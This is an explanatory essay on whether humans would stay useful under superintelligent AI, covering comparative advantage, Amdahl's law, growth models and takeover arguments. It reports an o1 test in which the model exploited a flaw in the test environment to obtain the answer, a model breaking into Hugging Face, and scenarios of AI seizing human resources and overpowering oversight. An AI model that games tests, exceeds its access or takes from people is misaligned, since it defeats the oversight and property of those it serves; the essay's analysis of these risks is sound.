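# Would humans still be useful to a world with superintelligent AI, and could human-AI hybrids help?

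## What is being asked, and the argument that humans would have nothing to offer

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a population of them, that exceeds the best humans at essentially every task. No such system exists yet. The question is what people could offer the economy or the AI itself once one did, and what would happen to them if they could offer nothing. It is partly a question for economics and partly one for the study of AI risk. Some people hope to avoid the problem by combining humans with machines, so that the two do not compete.

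People are economically useful if they can supply work or goods that others would pay for. They are strategically useful if someone has a reason other than paid work to keep them alive or cooperate with them, such as their control of infrastructure, their information or their power to do harm. A retired engineer who still holds the only password to a power station has no economic usefulness but is very useful strategically. The engineer has leverage, which is the ability to harm another party, or withhold a benefit from it, if it ignores one's interests.

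A human-AI hybrid is any system that combines human and machine thinking, either as a team or as a merger. In a team, a person and an AI system work on the same task through ordinary means such as screen, keyboard and speech. In a merger, a machine is physically connected to the brain or replaces brain functions. Because the two are so different, the success or failure of teams would not show whether mergers work.

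### The argument in five steps

The case that humans would have nothing to offer goes roughly like this:

1. AI will do every task better than any human. The evidence here comes from deployed systems, and from what they still need people for.
2. Copying an AI costs little, so there will be enough AI to cover all the work worth doing. Trade theory and growth models show how much depends on this.
3. A human added to such a system contributes nothing or slows it down. Controlled experiments and the record of computer chess test this for teams, and measurements of the brain test it for merger.
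4. Humans therefore have nothing to trade and nothing to threaten with. Trade theory bears on the trading, game theory on the threats.
5. Human survival and welfare therefore depend on what the AI, or whoever controls it, values. Game theory and moral theory offer reasons why a stronger party might keep a bargain anyway, and history has cases of people whose labour or arms stopped mattering.

The argument is logically weaker than it looks. A producer who is worse at everything may still have something to sell, as the economic idea of comparative advantage explains. A person with nothing to sell may still be able to make threats, as the retired engineer shows. The argument also leaves out property. People now own the land, the power plants and the chips, and an owner can live on rent without working for as long as somebody enforces the title.

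The argument that humans would have nothing to offer does not depend on AI being hostile. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes mass unemployment, disempowerment and human enfeeblement as systemic risks, which are harms that can arise from how AI fits into economies and governments even if no single system behaves badly.

### How near AI is to doing every task better

AI in late 2026 is close to the premise in parts of software work and some way off elsewhere. *When AI builds itself*, published in June by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives unusually detailed figures from inside an AI developer. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. On a recurring test in which the model must make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to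 about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The length of the tasks that models complete reliably, measured in human working time, has been doubling about every four months. METR, a research organisation, put one Claude model at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Anthropic still reports large gaps in its models' ability to choose goals. It also reports that its best model proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 64% of 129 cases, though it had picked cases where the researcher took a detour, and another Claude model did the judging. Apart from METR's, these figures come from Anthropic, which is reporting on its own product. An article from the University of Sydney argues that a deployed language model has fixed internal parameters and learns nothing while it runs, so the model that broke into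 the AI platform Hugging Face this summer was identical afterwards. This is true of the individual model, but it matters less if each model helps to build the next. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe AI as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies. Very little of this evidence concerns physical work, which the premise also covers.

The argument depends more on the premise about copying than people tend to notice. A brilliant worker has only so many hours, which leaves plenty for everyone else to do. A commenter on the essay *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that AI escapes this limit. If one can double the population of AIs, there is no need to choose between two tasks, and the opportunity cost of putting an AI on either (what it gives up by not doing something else) goes to zero. Zero seems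 too strong, because every copy needs chips and electricity, and Anthropic lists chip fabrication, energy and grid connections among the things that could hold AI back. The commenter also argues that, at some stage, the AI would lose more by leaving land and goods in human hands than by taking them. This second argument holds even if the opportunity cost is above zero. The comment gives no figures, but the trade argument has to answer it.

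### The human as a bottleneck

The claim that a human would only slow the system down comes from *On Controllability of AI* (2020) by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The paper describes several ways a person might control an intelligent machine, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might brake at once in the middle of the motorway, wait for a safe place, work out that the passenger wants a restroom, or ignore the order and drive to the gym because exercise would do the passenger good. Yampolskiy then considers a cyborg that joins human and AI in one entity. He grants that this may help at first, while the AI is narrow. But he argues that the AI will keep improving and the brain will not, so in time "the human component will become nothing but a bottleneck". The system would then drop the human, openly or in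 effect, and once the AI was superintelligent the human would have nothing of value to offer it.

Yampolskiy concedes in a footnote that genetic enhancement or uploading (copying a mind into a computer) might overcome the limits of a fixed brain, but he says this would replace humanity with what is essentially another species. The passage relies on reasoning, without experiments or measurements, and depends heavily on the assumption that the brain's contribution stays the same while everything around it speeds up.

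The arithmetic behind the worry comes from computer engineering. A serial bottleneck is a slow step that everything else must wait for, and which therefore limits the speed of the whole. Gene Amdahl made the point about parallel processors in 1967. Suppose a job takes one unit of time when a human does all of it. Let *h* be the share of that time which has to stay human, and let the machine do the rest *s* times faster. The human part still takes *h*, the rest now takes (1 − *h*)/*s*, and so

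speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

With *h* at 1% and *s* at 1,000, the new time is 0.01 + 0.00099 of the original, so the whole job goes about 91 times faster. The gain can't exceed 100 times, however fast the machine becomes. The table keeps the human share at 1% of the original time and varies only the machine's speed.

| Machine's speed-up on its part | Speed-up of the whole job | Human share of the new running time |
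|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | just under 100 | over 99.9% |

The human does the same work in every row. With a machine ten times faster, a rival who gave the human's step to the machine would finish only 9% faster, assuming the machine could do that step equally well. If the machine were a thousand times faster, the rival would be 11 times faster. So the pressure to remove people grows as machines get faster, even if people never get worse at their jobs.

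Something like this is already visible in AI research. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as in earlier years, but said the figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In a 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, so 8 times the code cannot mean 8 times the research. He estimates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

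Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size, though, and people with faster tools often take on bigger jobs. A person might spend one hour giving directions for a project that takes a machine another 99. If the machine becomes a thousand times faster and the project grows until it again fills 99 machine hours, the pair gets through about 990 times as much work in the same 100 hours, so the human's hour barely reduces the gain. Which calculation applies depends on whether the human's part grows with the output. Checking code does grow with it, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Choosing what to build may not grow, or may grow more slowly than the output.

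Nobody knows the value of *h*, either. The essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* discusses a study in which researchers followed 57 physicians for 430 hours. The physicians spent 27% of the working day face to face with patients. If that share had to stay human, AI could make medicine at most 3.7 times faster. But the study measured how the physicians spent their time, which may be much more or less than the work requires. The essay's other example is a radiologist who must by law sign each report. The signature takes seconds, so most of the working time can disappear while the legal requirement stays in force.

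Yampolskiy's word "bottleneck" also covers two conditions that have opposite consequences for the human. If only a person can do the slow step, everything waits for that person, who is then in a strong position to set a price. If the machine can also do the step, the person is redundant. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, Lex Fridman suggested something close to this second case, in which people might stay in the system like the appendix in the body, without much use but without blocking anything. Yampolskiy answered that they would be wasting energy by being there. His argument needs the second condition, with *h* falling all the way to zero. Amdahl's law cannot show that this will happen, and as long as *h* stays above zero, the law implies that whoever does the human part is in a fairly good position.

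### Output, income and treatment

Arguments about human usefulness often treat three separate questions as one: whether people can still produce anything of value, whether that work would earn them enough to live on, and whether others would treat them well if it didn't.

Even if humans can still produce something of value, they might not earn enough to live on. Someone whose work sells for one cent an hour is still producing something, but will starve if food costs a dollar a day. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* replies to David Oks, who had argued that ordinary people need not worry because humans working with AI would continue to produce more than AI alone. The reply accepts that some human labour may keep its value, but points out that this leaves open how many jobs there would be, what they would pay, how much bargaining power workers would have, and who would own the systems that produce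 the surplus. A commenter on the essay argues, more hopefully, that goods would probably get cheaper too, so the outcome depends on whether wages or prices fall faster.

Earning a wage does not determine how well people are treated either, since plenty of people live decently without working. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy gives the example of retirees, who have an income and find things to do. He counts a fully automated world in which people are still alive among the best outcomes available, and doubts that we will get it. Even there, people might lack a purpose, which Grey and Segerie call ikigai risk, after the Japanese word for what makes a life worth living. When the host asked why the few people in command of a controlled superintelligence would care about anyone else, Yampolskiy said they would want an audience to impress with their wealth.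 The host was sceptical, and that does seem a weak motive for eight billion lives to depend on. The comparison with retirees is also weak, because they have savings, votes and working relatives, and a society that still runs on human labour pays their pensions.

If treatment depends on goodwill alone, people have reason to want some leverage as well. Yampolskiy thinks they would have very little. He says in the same interview that humans have always been able to restrain one another because they all have about the same power, so a group can control any one person, and that a vast gap in intelligence would end this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more measured. People have real means of control because they build AI systems, supply their infrastructure, write the rules and authorise deployment. These work only if those in charge can recognise a problem, have time to respond and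 have a workable way to stop the system. An organisation may keep the authority to shut an AI down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it, in which case its threat to do so carries little weight.

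## Reasoning from trade: what comparative advantage does and does not guarantee

The economist David Ricardo set out the principle of comparative advantage for trade between countries in 1817, and it is now the usual economic reply to the fear that AI will leave people with nothing to do. A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make the good with fewer resources than another producer. It has a comparative advantage if it can make the good at a lower opportunity cost, which means giving up less of something else. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a master weaver who is better than the apprentice at every job in the workshop but still leaves the bobbins to the apprentice, because the master's time is worth more at the loom.

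### The joule example

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies the principle to a human and an AI that both make hamburgers and cat videos, and measures the energy each uses in joules.

| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per video | Hamburgers given up to make one video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| AI | 5 | 20 | 4 |

The human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a video, while the AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. But the AI gives up four hamburgers to make a video and the human gives up only one, so the human has the comparative advantage in videos. If the human trades a video for two hamburgers, the human gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20.

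Both sides gain if the AI gives the human between one and four hamburgers for a video, and bargaining determines the exact number. The AI would never give more than four, because it could make the video itself with the energy it uses to make four hamburgers. So however well the human bargains, 10,000 joules of human work can't buy anything that takes the AI more than 20 joules to produce.

The AI would gain more by stealing the human's energy than by trading. A swap saves it 10 joules, while the theft would give it 10,000, enough for 500 videos. The post estimates that if the human could make a hundred videos in a day, and history ended that night, the AI would attempt the theft even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. This estimate seems to leave out the trade that the AI would lose by trying. A hundred swaps save it 1,000 joules and the theft yields a million, so if a failed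 attempt ended the trade, the chance of success would have to be better than about one in a thousand. That is still a very low threshold, although the calculation leaves out any punishment, which game theory would take into account.

Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage implies that there is a deal both sides prefer to no deal. It doesn't guarantee that people could live on what the deal pays. For that, AI has to be in limited supply, deals with people have to be cheap to arrange, and people have to keep what they own. The energy, land and food that keep people alive must also not be worth more in some other use.

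### A limit on the supply of AI

The best-known case for well-paid human work is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which the economics writer Noah Smith published in 2024 and reposted with clarifications in 2026. Smith grants that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, so his claim covers superintelligence in terms of ability. But he assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits.

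Smith's argument depends on compute, the computing capacity that AI needs and people don't. There will always be a finite amount of it, so whoever controls it has to choose what to use it for. In his example, a gigaflop (a unit of compute) can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, and a human doctor can produce $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would lose $1,000 of value, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human, even though the AI is five times better at it. Smith adds that if AI made everyone rich, with output of $10 million per person, people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

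Copying the AI lowers what a human can charge. In the example, an hour of AI is worth $2,000 because somebody has an engineering job worth that much. As more copies become available, they finish the most valuable projects and move on to less valuable ones, and the rent of a gigaflop falls to the value of the most valuable job left. If a human doctor does a fifth as much medical work per hour as the AI, nobody will pay her more than a fifth of that rent.

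| Rent of the AI per hour | Most the human doctor can charge per hour |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $100 | $20 |
| $10 | $2 |
| $1 | $0.20 |

(In the top row, her limit is $200, which is what an hour of her work is worth to patients.) Her comparative advantage in medicine is the same throughout the table, and somebody will hire her at each of these prices, but by the bottom row she earns too little to buy lunch.

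Smith has often heard this objection, usually as the claim that he doesn't see how cheap compute will get. He replies that comparative advantage matters however abundant AI becomes, because more AI creates more wealth, which increases demand for what AI does best and so keeps raising the opportunity cost of using it for anything else. He is right that this cost can't reach zero while compute has any other use, but it can still fall a long way. The doctor's wage depends on the price of one unit of AI, and the price of a single calculation has collapsed over decades in which total spending on computing rose.

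He also cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not risen that fast, so he concludes that something other than energy limits the supply of compute. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that compute will stay expensive, because a factory that costs twice as much may produce far more than twice the computing power.

Smith clarified in 2026 that he meant good jobs were possible if there are limits on AI that don't apply to people. Many readers had taken him to say that good jobs were certain. His examples are shortages of compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use, and he thinks both amount to a limit on data centres. He now supports some legal limit, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. He also points to a growth model by Korinek and Suh in which wages drop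 abruptly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last human task.

### The cost of dealing with people

In the joule example, trading itself uses no energy. The AI can save at most 15 joules per video, and only if the human accepts a single hamburger in return. If finding the human, explaining the job, checking the result and delivering the goods used more than 15 joules of the AI's energy, no exchange rate would make the trade worthwhile. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's original post, argues that an AI could do many jobs in less time than a customer would need to explain them to a person.

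According to the same reply, human work would be worse as well as slower. Few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. A reader defending Smith answered that people would be far cheaper, because all the AIs would be busy with fusion, quantum computing and curing disease, and diverting one would be very expensive.

The defence works where quantity can make up for quality, as it can in typing but not in surgery, where five mediocre surgeons can't replace a good one. Suppose Smith's patient needs exactly one appointment, worth $1,000 from the AI or $200 from the human. If the AI appointment costs $800, the patient gains $200, the same as from a free appointment with the human. If it costs less, the human can't get the job even by working for free. She would have to find other work, where a poor result is still worth having. In jobs that use valuable materials,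 a careless worker may also waste more than their labour saves, and so not be worth employing even for free.

Even if there is other work, people may not be able to move into it fast enough. Smith himself imagines medicine becoming a job for AI and then going back to humans a decade later because AI has become more valuable elsewhere, but by then the medical schools would have shrunk drastically.

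### Ownership, and the inputs that keep people alive

In the joule example, the human owns 10,000 joules of energy and uses it all to make one video. The AI could use the same energy to make 2,000 hamburgers. If it couldn't steal the energy and had to bid against other AIs, it would pay close to 2,000 hamburgers for it, so a human with a secure title should sell the energy instead of making videos. A human without any energy would have to buy 10,000 joules at about that price to make a video that sells for at most four hamburgers. The same productivity gap can therefore make an energy owner rich and leave a worker who owns no energy with nothing to sell.

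If ownership is not secure, the danger is expropriation, taking resources by force or law without payment the owner would accept. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* considers why strong countries don't usually do this to weak ones. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone by a factor of 500. Much of a country's wealth is in its people, whom an invader would have to win over, and its infrastructure, which the invader would have to rebuild. War also damages the attacker, and a government may be unable to persuade its own elites and public to go to war. Most of these reasons weaken if the stronger side is a superintelligence that has no use for the weaker side's people and no public to persuade.

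If ownership is secure but very unequal, people without property may be unable to afford food. AI and people both need energy, and Smith accepts that AI owners might bid up its price until ordinary people could no longer buy fuel or food. He compares this to agribusiness taking most of the water in the Colorado River, and to the cash crops that probably worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s. He expects that governments would step in by limiting AI's use of resources or taxing its owners. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that this is a prediction that politicians won't let people starve, and no longer an argument from comparative advantage. That criticism seems right, and Smith comes close to conceding it when he later supports limits on data centres.

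Horses come up in nearly every version of this debate. Engines replaced them even though they had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith argues that although feed got cheaper, horses also took up urban land and human time, and people found more profitable uses for both.

Ricardo's theory doesn't cover horses, though, so they don't refute it. In his theory, each country can refuse to trade and be left alone, so neither has to accept a deal that leaves it worse off than self-sufficiency. A horse had no such choice, since its owner decided what work it did and whether to keep feeding it. An owner can use comparative advantage to divide work among the animals and machines he keeps, but not to decide which of them are worth keeping. A dictator who conquered a country could likewise use it to assign people to jobs, but it would give him no reason to pay them.

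So people are in a better position than horses as long as they can refuse a deal and live on their own resources. If they kept enough land, energy and tools, they could go on trading with one another however productive the AIs became. *Will we ever run out of new jobs* quotes Daron Acemoglu and Pascal Restrepo, who argued in 2018 that humans, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. This may well hold for AI systems that are good at established work and poor at new work. It is much less reassuring about a superintelligence, which would also learn the new tasks faster than people.

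### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, discusses the case of an AI that acts for itself. He was answering advocates of faster AI development, some of whom argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would not need Earth.

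Yudkowsky imagines an AI that builds a shell around the Sun to collect its light, and asks what it would cost to leave a hole for Earth. The answer is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere that reaches from the Sun to Earth. With *R* for Earth's radius and *d* for its distance from the Sun,

share of sunlight = π*R*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18. He could easily afford to give that to a stranger, but he doesn't.

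Offering Arnault something in return wouldn't help much either. Even if he would get $77 of enjoyment out of an Oreo, he won't pay $77 for one while shops sell them for less. (The AI's limit of four hamburgers per video works the same way.) Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's result and gives his own example, in which two countries make hot dogs and buns, and trade saves the stronger country one hour of work out of 26 and the weaker one five out of 50. But he objects that such examples assume both sides' labour will go on existing whatever happens. To earn $77 of sunlight, people would have to produce more from it than the superintelligence could, in goods that it valued, and he thinks it would be strange if they did.

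Yudkowsky says that this argument is narrow. It shows that an AI that doesn't care about us won't spare us just because doing so would take few resources. If the AI did care, sparing us would be easy, since a human body runs on about 100 watts and the whole population on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The comparison with Arnault is also imperfect, because the sunlight is already ours. Arnault declines to hand over $77, but he doesn't break into houses to take it either. The argument therefore holds only if the AI will take from us as well as refuse to give, and faces nothing like a police force.

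The argument also depends on the AI always wanting more energy. Yudkowsky defends this separately, arguing that companies will keep training AI to be persistent because persistence solves hard problems. He cites a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target computer failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. This is decent evidence that training can produce persistence at a task, but it falls far short of showing that training would produce a desire for all the Sun's light.

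### Ants, dogs and the ability to make a deal

Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or carrying glue into a crack. She is responding to the common claim that an AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants, which she thinks misjudges what ants could offer. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to make the job attractive. She guesses that a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for that, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. We can't get this work by force, because all we can do to ants is kill them and take their dirt.

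On her account, we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. We can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return, and they may not have the memory to keep a promise. AI systems can talk to us, so we won't face this obstacle with them. A deal might not take much conversation. If ants could understand that they would get honey for leaving the house and poison for staying, both sides would gain.

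Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI will probably be able to do everything we do at some point, though not necessarily when it becomes very powerful. Her example of paying ants to leave the house may hold up longest, because leaving takes no skill. We would pay them in honey to avoid the cost of removing them. This is closer to strategic usefulness than to a job, and it would last only as long as removing the ants cost more than the honey.

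Dogs are a problem for her argument. They can follow instructions and understand rewards, yet we own them, breed them to suit us and keep any money they earn, such as a film dog's fee. Giving a dog a treat for good behaviour is a sort of trade, but the dog has no property and can't look for another employer. Communication therefore makes command possible as well as trade. Unlike dogs, humans can understand contracts, hold property and organise, but these abilities protect them only if the stronger party can't override them.

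### Krier, Oks and Deming

Much of this debate was repeated in the 2025–2026 arguments about AI and jobs. Seb Krier, who works on frontier AI policy at Google DeepMind, published a web tool that divides tasks between ten humans and ten AIs. Even when the AIs are better at everything, total output is highest if the humans do some of the work, such as crafts or therapy. The tool correctly illustrates Ricardo's theory, but it holds the number of AIs fixed, and copying would increase that number. An AI also seems unlikely to want therapy for humans, so much of this trade would be between humans.

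Simon Lermen criticised the tool, and *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* replied that he had read far too much into it. Krier himself had said that comparative advantage wouldn't be enough for people to flourish. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* argues that these disputes are nearly always about what AI will be able to do, since the price of labour must fall towards zero if AI is cheap enough and capable enough at every task. That seems right about wages but not about ownership, because two people could agree completely about AI's abilities and still disagree about whether it would respect property.

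Krier later set out a fuller view, in which people keep their place in the economy as long as a human working with AI does even slightly better than AI alone. He expects this period to last perhaps 10 to 20 years. He thinks it would end when AI is so superior that people get in the way, compute is abundant, bottlenecks have disappeared, and nobody wants anything made by humans. His optimism therefore applies to human-level AI and the transition, and he doesn't promise that it extends to superintelligence. But his last condition is too demanding, because most people could be out of work long before demand for human work fell to nothing.

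David Oks also deals mainly with present systems and those that might soon follow. In a passage quoted in Daigle's *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*, he writes that "labor substitution is about comparative advantage, not absolute advantage", and that what matters is whether adding a human increases the output of the whole process. He thinks it clearly does in software, partly because somebody has to tell the AI what the customer wants. He notes that job postings for software engineers rose in the year after Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code.

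But this is not quite Ricardo's principle. Under Ricardo's assumptions a comparative advantage is almost guaranteed, because two producers only have to differ in their relative costs. Whether a human improves a joint product is an empirical question, and the answer could change between 2026 and 2030. Oks expects organisational bottlenecks to slow any change. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* agrees for 2026 to 2029, but expects the bottlenecks to matter much less from 2030 to 2034, as new firms built around AI compete with old ones. It also doubts Oks's claim that growing demand will absorb the gains in productivity. AI may well lead to far more video, for instance, but one person with a good idea could now make a commercial that used to need a director, a camera operator and an editor.

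David Deming, an economist and the dean of Harvard College, makes a stronger claim than either of them. In a 2026 episode of his podcast, he argued that work would not disappear even if machines were better than people at everything, and he explicitly included superintelligence. In the Kenan Institute's *Q&A with David Deming*, he said he doubted that AI would get that far, but that there would be gains from trade even if it did. He describes Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, as his friendly adversary on whether comparative advantage would still hold if AI were free and could be copied without limit.

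AI won't be free, so Deming is right that some trade would still be worthwhile, as long as arranging it cost less than the gain. But for a worker, the difference between free and nearly free AI is small.

*What will remain for people to do* gives two reasons besides comparative advantage why paid work might survive. Customers may prefer a person to do some things, and they may think that some decisions require a human's moral judgement. Neither reason depends on compute being scarce, because an AI would not be human however many copies of it were running. In this respect both reasons are stronger than Smith's argument, but they depend on customers who have these preferences and the money to act on them. People with property or pensions might keep paying for human teachers and musicians for a very long time. An AI buying for its own purposes would have no obvious reason to pay extra for a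 human.

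## Growth models: wages and output when machines can do all work

Noah Smith's case for well-paid human work depends on AI staying expensive to run. We can't tell from Ricardo's principle whether AI will stay expensive, because the principle takes the number of producers as given. Growth economists treat machines as something people accumulate over time, and study how this affects wages.

The clearest treatment so far is *We Won't be Missed* (2025) by Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. He makes two assumptions. The first is that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn compute into every kind of useful work, including physical work. A superintelligence would easily meet this definition. The second is that compute is finite at any moment but keeps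 growing without limit. His results follow from these assumptions by proofs that anyone can check, so the assumptions need the most scrutiny.

### What a replaceable worker earns

For each kind of work, Restrepo writes

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *X* is the amount of work done, *L* is the human labour that goes into it, *Q* is the compute that goes into it, and *α* is the compute needed to do what one person does. If *α* is 4, then 40 units of compute replace ten people. While nobody knows how to automate a job, its *α* is infinite. AGI makes every *α* finite, though some may be so high that automation is not worth the expense.

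He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and national defence. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity and a bounded price while everything else grows, and here he suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support, the courts and probably academic economics. (This is a different use of "bottleneck" from Yampolskiy's, for whom it meant a person who slows a machine down.)

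In the long run, machines do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If some kinds were left entirely to people, that work would become scarcer relative to the machines' work, because compute would keep growing and the number of people would not. It would eventually become so valuable that it would be profitable to move compute into it. This is consistent with comparative advantage because, as Restrepo points out, a very large country trading with a small one often makes both goods itself, and its costs then set the prices.

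An example shows what this does to wages. Ten people live in an economy with two kinds of work, transport and repairs, and total output is the square root of the product of transport and repairs. One unit of compute does one unit of transport. At first only people can do repairs, and each person can do one unit. Later, machines can also do repairs, using four units of compute per unit of repairs.

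| Compute | Output while repairs need people | Wage per person | Output once machines can do repairs | Wage per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 1.6 | 35 | 1 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 260 | 1 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 316 | 15.8 | 2,510 | 1 | 0.4% |

As long as repairs need people, more compute makes the repairers more valuable, and they receive half of all income however large the economy gets. Once machines can do repairs, the wage stays at 1.

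The reason is that people and compute now belong to a single pool. Ten people who each save four units of compute are worth 40 units, and output in the example is simply (compute + 40)/4. Restrepo proves that something similar happens with any production function that meets his conditions. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, output approaches

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *H* is the compute it would take to replace everybody, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other's effect. Afterwards they only add up.

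The wage is *A* times the worker's own *α*, or ¼ × 4 = 1 in the example. Nobody will pay more, because renting the compute would be cheaper. Labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which tends to zero as *Q* grows. Supplementary work that stays with people adds another term to the formula, but that term is bounded too, because somebody would automate the work if its wage exceeded the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker.

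Smith's doctor did worse than this, because her wage kept falling as the rent of AI fell. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute also falls for a while, but it stops falling at *A*. With more compute, the economy can expand every kind of bottleneck work in proportion, so the newest unit is about as useful as the ones before it. This holds only if nothing else runs short, and much of the disagreement between the optimistic and pessimistic models is about that condition.

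Output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. If machines also do the research, output grows at (1 + 1/*β*) times the growth rate of compute, where *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With compute growing 30% a year and *β* equal to 2, output would grow 45% a year. That is far faster than historical growth, but it isn't the runaway growth that some other models predict.

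### What people are worth in flops

Restrepo puts the computing power of one brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ flops, although elsewhere in the chapter his range starts at 10¹⁶. Eight billion people would then have 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷ flops in total. He puts today's computers at 10²¹, so on his figures humanity has 8,000 to 8 million times the computing power of its machines. Machines would match humanity after their computing power doubled 13 times on the low estimate, or 23 times on the high one.

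His figures for the past suggest how long that might take. The world's computers went from about 10¹⁵ flops in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007. The figure of 10²¹ rests on a count of graphics chips and AI processors from early 2023, so the last thousandfold increase took about 16 years, or 1.6 years per doubling. At that pace machines would draw level between about 2044 and 2060. The counts cover different kinds of hardware, which makes these dates very rough. In the distant future he allows for as much as 10⁵⁴ flops, next to which any of the estimates for people is negligible. (*Fortune*'s account of the paper, Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ flops for all human brains combined, which is actually the upper estimate for one.)

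The count from 2023 is badly out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, published a newer estimate in October 2026 that counts how many agents could run at once, which may be a better unit. According to its *Economic impact of AI*, the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they used the most capable models, or billions if they used efficient open models. If one agent using the most capable models could replace one person, the number of these agents would need to double another five and a half to eight times to match eight billion people. Agents can't yet replace most people, but they can run around the clock.

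The two calculations differ because *α* is the compute that a machine uses to do a job, and a machine may do it quite differently from a brain. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* gives guesses for office work that its author says are mostly "pulled out of thin air". An hour of routine work might take a language model 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), or 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations, against about 10²¹ for a brain in the same hour. An hour of frontier research might take 10 billion tokens, which needs one to ten times as much computation as the brain. If this is even roughly right, a clerk's work is worth a tiny fraction of the compute that the brain figures suggest.

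The post also includes a calculator for the market in mental work. In its scenarios, a shortage of compute rarely protects jobs, and would do so only if there were a great many extremely valuable tasks that each used an enormous amount of compute. The calculator leaves out physical work and jobs that customers want a human to do, and its author calls it an intuition pump.

The crossover comes sooner if machines need less compute to replicate human work. Each halving of *α* across the economy has the same effect on labour's share as a doubling of compute. It also lowers the cap on wages measured in compute, but not necessarily what those wages can buy. If machines become twice as efficient at everything, each worker replaces half as much compute, but each unit of compute produces twice as much. In the example, halving the compute needed for both transport and repairs leaves the wage at 1.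 If only the compute needed for repairs falls, from four units to one, the wage drops to 0.5. Workers therefore lose when AI gets better at their own job and gain when it gets better at producing what they buy.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance, measured on tests of maths, science and games of skill, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If an AI that can do a job cost $200 an hour today and its price fell at that rate, it would cost about $15 an hour in one year and $1.20 in two. For a worker to live on a wage that matched the AI's price, food and housing prices would need to fall just as fast, which is very unlikely because both take land.

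### The no-AI zone

Restrepo claims that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. His proof starts from the premise that in a competitive economy, no rearrangement of production would raise output. Suppose a small fraction *n* of the workforce, with the same mix of skills as the whole, moved to a zone where people work exactly as they did before AI. If doubling all inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale), the zone would produce *n* times the old total wage bill. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers were adding, which is *n* times the new wage bill. Since the move can't raise total output, this loss must be at least as large as what the zone produces, so the new wage bill is at least as large as the old one.

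The proof is valid, but it compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute. Without compute, the ten people in the earlier example would split evenly between transport and repairs and earn 0.5 each. With machines that can do everything, they earn 1 each, which is consistent with the proof. But they earned 5 each when the economy had 1,000 units of compute and machines couldn't yet do repairs, so their pay has fallen by 80%.

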